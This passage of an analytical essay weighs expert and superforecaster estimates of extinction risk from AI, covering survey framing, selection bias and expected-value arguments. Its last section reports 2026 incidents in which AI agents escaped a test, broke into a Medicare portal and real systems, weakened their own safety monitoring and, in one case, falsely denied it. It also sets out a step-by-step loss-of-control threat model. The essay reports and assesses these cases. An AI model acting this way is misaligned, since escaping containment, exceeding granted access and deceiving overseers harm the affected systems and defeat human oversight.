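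Other statements from 2025 and 2026 are more alarmed, but they come from narrower or less neutral groups. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns of "a real risk" that AI will advance beyond people's ability to understand or control it. The signatories, who included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked the American government to help develop ways of slowing the whole industry together. Petitions attract people who agree with them, so this one doesn't show what employees who didn't sign think. In September, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible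 loss of control in the very near term, as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that by November more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Someone could hold that view because of cyberattacks or job losses rather than extinction. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, surveyed 111 national security specialists for *Safety Takes a Back Seat*. Of these, 61% put the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe at or above the threshold they would set for continuing to pursue American leadership in AI. A catastrophe need not mean extinction, and the Future of Life Institute supported the project. However, the specialists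 answered before the 2026 incidents.

### What an estimate is worth

The form of a question can greatly change the forecasts people give. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked participants one of two nearly equivalent questions: when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, or when they could do every occupation. Participants gave even odds by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, 69 years later. In another comparison, people asked for the year by which they would give even odds named one 17 years away, while the probabilities others gave for fixed years implied one 34 years away.

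Estimates of very small probabilities are even more sensitive to how the question is asked. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to predict rare events, asked about human extinction by 2100 in two formats. Respondents who answered as a percentage gave a median of 5%. Those who filled in "1 in X" gave a median 750,000 times smaller, or about one in 15 million. Perhaps people who type 5% often mean "unlikely", as some participants in the AI Impacts poll seemed to. Researchers are more used to numbers than the public, but nobody has shown that the format doesn't affect their answers too.

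Survey results also depend on who chooses to respond. Grace and colleagues checked for bias and found that most groups of researchers had taken part at similar rates, but this can't show whether worried researchers were more likely to respond than unworried ones of the same age and field. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 people and report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. The 4,260 responses they analysed came from about 4% of those invited.

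Knowing how to train a neural network is relevant to judging the risk, but humanity's survival also depends on governments, armies, markets and luck. Grace and colleagues themselves warn that AI researchers may lack skill in forecasting. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting political and economic events, are much less alarmed. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, their median probability of extinction by AI before 2100 was 0.38%, compared with 3% among specialists on the dangers under discussion, and months of argument barely narrowed the gap. However, the tournament ended before ChatGPT came out. The superforecasters also earned their record on questions that resolve within months or a few years, and their skill may not carry over to an unprecedented event decades away.

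Experts may disagree simply because they have not all thought about the same arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts, who fell into two camps. One regards AI as a controllable tool, and the other regards it as an agent that people may fail to control. Of those surveyed, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives a system reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. This may be because knowledge brings concern, as campaigners will say, or because people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject.

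### How sure anyone can be

When a weather forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain, people can check the forecaster's record, because it should rain on about a tenth of such days. No comparable record exists for extinction. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, makes this complaint about Hubinger's figure. A number makes a personal judgement look like a measurement and lends authority to a claim that has no data behind it. (Shendruk also restates Hubinger's "within the next decade" as "by 2030", which makes the claim much bolder than it was.)

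Price accepts that such probabilities are rough but denies that this makes them useless. Risk managers often have to rely on experts' judgement because no large trials exist. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, killing seven people, NASA's managers had been aiming for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while the agency's engineers put the risk nearer one in 100. The shuttles eventually flew 135 times and two were lost, a rate much closer to the engineers' rough estimate than to the managers' precise-looking figure. The comparison favours AI experts somewhat, since the shuttle engineers were judging an existing machine whose parts they had tested.

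Waiting won't settle the matter quickly. Someone might think it equally likely that AI has a 10% chance of ending humanity within a decade and that it has no chance. If the danger is spread evenly over the decade, a safe first year should lower that person's confidence in the 10% theory from 50% to 49.7%. If the theory instead put the chance at 95%, confidence in it should fall to 43% after one safe year and 29% after three. MIRI's prediction, however, has no date and applies only once superintelligence exists, so safe years before then can't count against it and sceptics have little to test.

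Near certainty also requires a very strong argument. MIRI's case can be divided into five steps: someone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, it has aims its makers did not intend, people fail to correct it in time, it can overpower them, and pursuing its aims kills everyone. Someone who accepts the first step and is 90% sure of each of the others should put the chance of catastrophe at about 66%. Reaching 95% requires almost 99% confidence in each of the four. Yudkowsky and Soares would object that the steps are not independent, because a machine capable enough to resist correction is probably capable enough to overpower people. They also think that there are many routes to disaster and very few to success. If so, multiplying the probabilities understates the danger. But someone still has to show that nearly every route ends badly, and most AI researchers who have considered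 the question don't believe it.

The same standard applies to people who are certain of the opposite. LeCun's estimate of less than 0.01% means being wrong less than once in 10,000 such judgements, and there is about as much evidence for it as for 95%. If the risk is unknowable, nobody can know that it is negligible. The lack of evidence justifies a wide range of estimates and some modesty, so the charge of overconfidence is fair against both MIRI's title and Trump's use of "hoax". Short slogans encourage overconfidence, and lectures may too, since newcomers at the Harvard event became surer of their views after an hour.

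Past forecasts are better evidence about the speed of AI progress than about its dangers. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers brought forward by 13 years the date when they expected machines to outperform people at everything. Kestin and Soares note that AI reached a winning standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad more than a decade before forecasters had expected. By contrast, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that a group of forecasters were mostly accurate about how AI would score on tests of AI research in 2025. Three-quarters of that group gave more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI as capable as people at everything. Their accuracy is a reason to take seriously their forecasts of how fast AI will improve, but it doesn't show that they are right about the danger, because someone can predict test scores correctly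 and still misjudge whether people will keep control of AI.

People who ask a chatbot for a second opinion are likely to come away with a false impression of agreement. Kauk put the 2023 survey's question to 241 AI models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers' 0% to 70%. Loss of control was the most likely cause in 88% of answers. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating published polls and other human writing rather than assessing the risk independently. More expensive models gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive, but this may reflect differences in training as easily as insight. In Kasperson and colleagues' terms, a chatbot is a new amplification station that reinforces the estimate while leaving out the researchers' disagreement.

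### How much attention a small chance deserves

Even if the probability is low and uncertain, campaigners can argue that the danger deserves attention because so much is at stake. Price's slogan for this is "big bang, low bar", meaning that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. Dismissing a real threat of extinction does far more harm than investigating a false one, so Price places the heavier burden of proof on those who would dismiss the danger.

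Price suggests commercial aviation as a rough guide to the risk people tolerate. With about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, roughly one flight in 10 million has a serious accident. Price treats this as the most risk anyone should accept from a technology that threatens the species. LeCun's upper limit of 0.01% is a thousand times higher. The comparison is imperfect, because aviation was far more dangerous when it was new and became safe as engineers studied its accidents, whereas humanity could not learn from its own extinction. The benchmark also leaves out what people would lose if AI were delayed or given up, which a fair comparison has to include.

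Suppose a one-year pause would delay medical advances that would have saved a million lives. The expected number of deaths from extinction is the probability of extinction times eight billion, and the pause is worthwhile if it lowers that number by more than a million.

| Chance of extinction without the pause | Expected deaths | Share of the danger the pause must remove |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (median researcher, 2023) | 400 million | 1 in 400 |
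| 0.38% (median superforecaster, 2022) | About 30 million | 1 in 30 |
| 0.01% (LeCun's upper limit) | 800,000 | More than all of it |

The million lives are invented, and the first two estimates include some disasters or dates that a pause might not affect, but the calculation still shows where the dispute matters. Someone who accepts either of the first two estimates could want a pause without believing MIRI, provided that the pause would work. If LeCun's figure is right, no pause could justify that loss of life. Whatever the probability, a pause that merely lets a less careful rival catch up removes none of the danger and might add to it, so taking the risk seriously does not mean accepting every remedy.

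An obvious weakness of this calculation is that it would justify alarm about any invented catastrophe. A stranger could announce that radio signals are attracting hostile aliens and give the invasion a one in 10,000 chance. The expected loss would again be 800,000 lives, and the stranger could always raise it by claiming that more planets were at risk. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which an unarmed mugger persuades Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising an enormous reward. Someone could just as easily claim that only superintelligence will save humanity from the aliens, and the same calculation would then rule out a pause.

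Price gives two answers. A practical rule must rely on the expertise of the people raising the concern, and in AI these include leading scientists such as Stuart Russell. The probabilities they give are also "very far from tiny", so the argument doesn't depend on multiplying a minute chance by an enormous loss. These answers deal with the aliens example, but they make the whole argument depend on the expert estimates, with all the faults of framing and selection described above. The estimates need not be accurate to justify research, testing and planning, as long as informed people can't rule out a chance of, say, one in a thousand. They would need to be much better to show that the benefits of a permanent ban would outweigh its drawbacks.

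The ideology that Gebru and Torres attack has less bearing on whether the alarm goes beyond the evidence than one might expect. Longtermists count trillions of people who might be born in the future, which makes extinction outweigh almost anything else. The table counts only people alive now, so it does not depend on accepting longtermism. An argument's origin also does not determine whether it is sound, though it can be a reason to check who chose the questions. Gebru and Torres have a stronger case about priorities, because a movement that ranks harms by their chance of ending humanity will always put discrimination near the bottom.

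Some evidence on whether the danger has had more attention than it merits comes from Silva, who used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences. Safety research rose from 0.5% of papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025 and overtook ethics research. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers, and none of the 2,182 safety papers named Black or African-diaspora communities. These figures are evidence that the field is lopsided. But Silva's definition of safety covers securing and interpreting AI systems as well as preventing catastrophe, so the share of papers about extinction is at most 6.4% and probably far lower. Safety's growing share also doesn't mean that ethics research shrank, and the experiments and funding records showed little sign that one concern drives out the other. Only 6% of voters named AI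 as a top issue, which is hard to call too much attention if even the superforecasters are roughly right about the risk.

### What happened in 2026

In July 2026, an OpenAI model escaped from a test in an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Critics can no longer say that AI systems escape human control only in thought experiments. The model also engaged in deception, according to the firm Engagious, and the story swayed conservatives in its dial tests.

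The escape was one of many incidents. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In June, an agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, and the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Later, two agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of them falsely denied it. OpenAI thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but admitted it had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

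Anthropic disclosed four incidents of its own between July and September. It had set Claude models to attack practice targets and told them they were in a simulation. But a configuration error had connected the models to the internet, and they broke into real systems. One uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

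The argument from loss of control to extinction has several steps, and the incidents support some of them much better than others.

| Step | Evidence from these incidents |
|---|---|
| Agents pursue a task by means that nobody approved | Strong, from several companies |
| Agents get past the barriers meant to contain them | Strong, though in some cases the barrier was already broken |
| Agents weaken or mislead the people supervising them | A few cases, with disputed or unknown causes |
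| People notice and still cannot stop them | None |
| Agents have lasting aims that conflict with human survival | None |
| Agents could overpower humanity | None |

These incidents partly undermine Narayanan and Kapoor's account. They expected people to withhold power from AI until it had proved reliable, but the escaped model and the Claude models gained access that nobody had decided to give them, so their makers had no chance to withhold it. Much else about the incidents still fits the idea of AI as a normal technology. A misconfigured network and an escape that went unnoticed for a week are familiar computer security failures with familiar remedies. The Claude models had been instructed to break into systems. A human security tester who had been told that the target was a mock-up might have made a similar mistake, though a careful one would have stopped when the evidence changed.

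The more likely the incidents were to happen anyway, the less they should change someone's estimate of the risk. Suppose such incidents were certain to have happened by now in a world heading for extinction by AI, and had a 50% chance of happening through ordinary carelessness in a safe world. Seeing them should then double the odds of extinction. A person who began at 5% should move to about 9.5%, one who began at LeCun's 0.01% to 0.02%, and one who began at 95% to 97%. With these invented but not unreasonable numbers, the evidence favours the campaigners but leaves the three people nearly as far apart as before. A critic who thinks careless companies were bound to have such accidents should hardly change their estimate.

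The published cases are also a poor sample. Companies choose what to disclose, and several incidents happened in tests designed to bring out an AI system's skill at hacking. Nineteen cases in a thousand runs would also be far more worrying than nineteen in a billion. It would be more useful than another survey if an outside body collected the number of serious incidents per million hours of agents' work from every company, using the same definitions. If the rate fell while agents became more capable, that would be good evidence that ordinary engineering can keep them under control. If it rose despite the companies' repairs, or if an agent went on resisting after people had found it and tried to shut it down, the sceptics' position would be much harder to defend.
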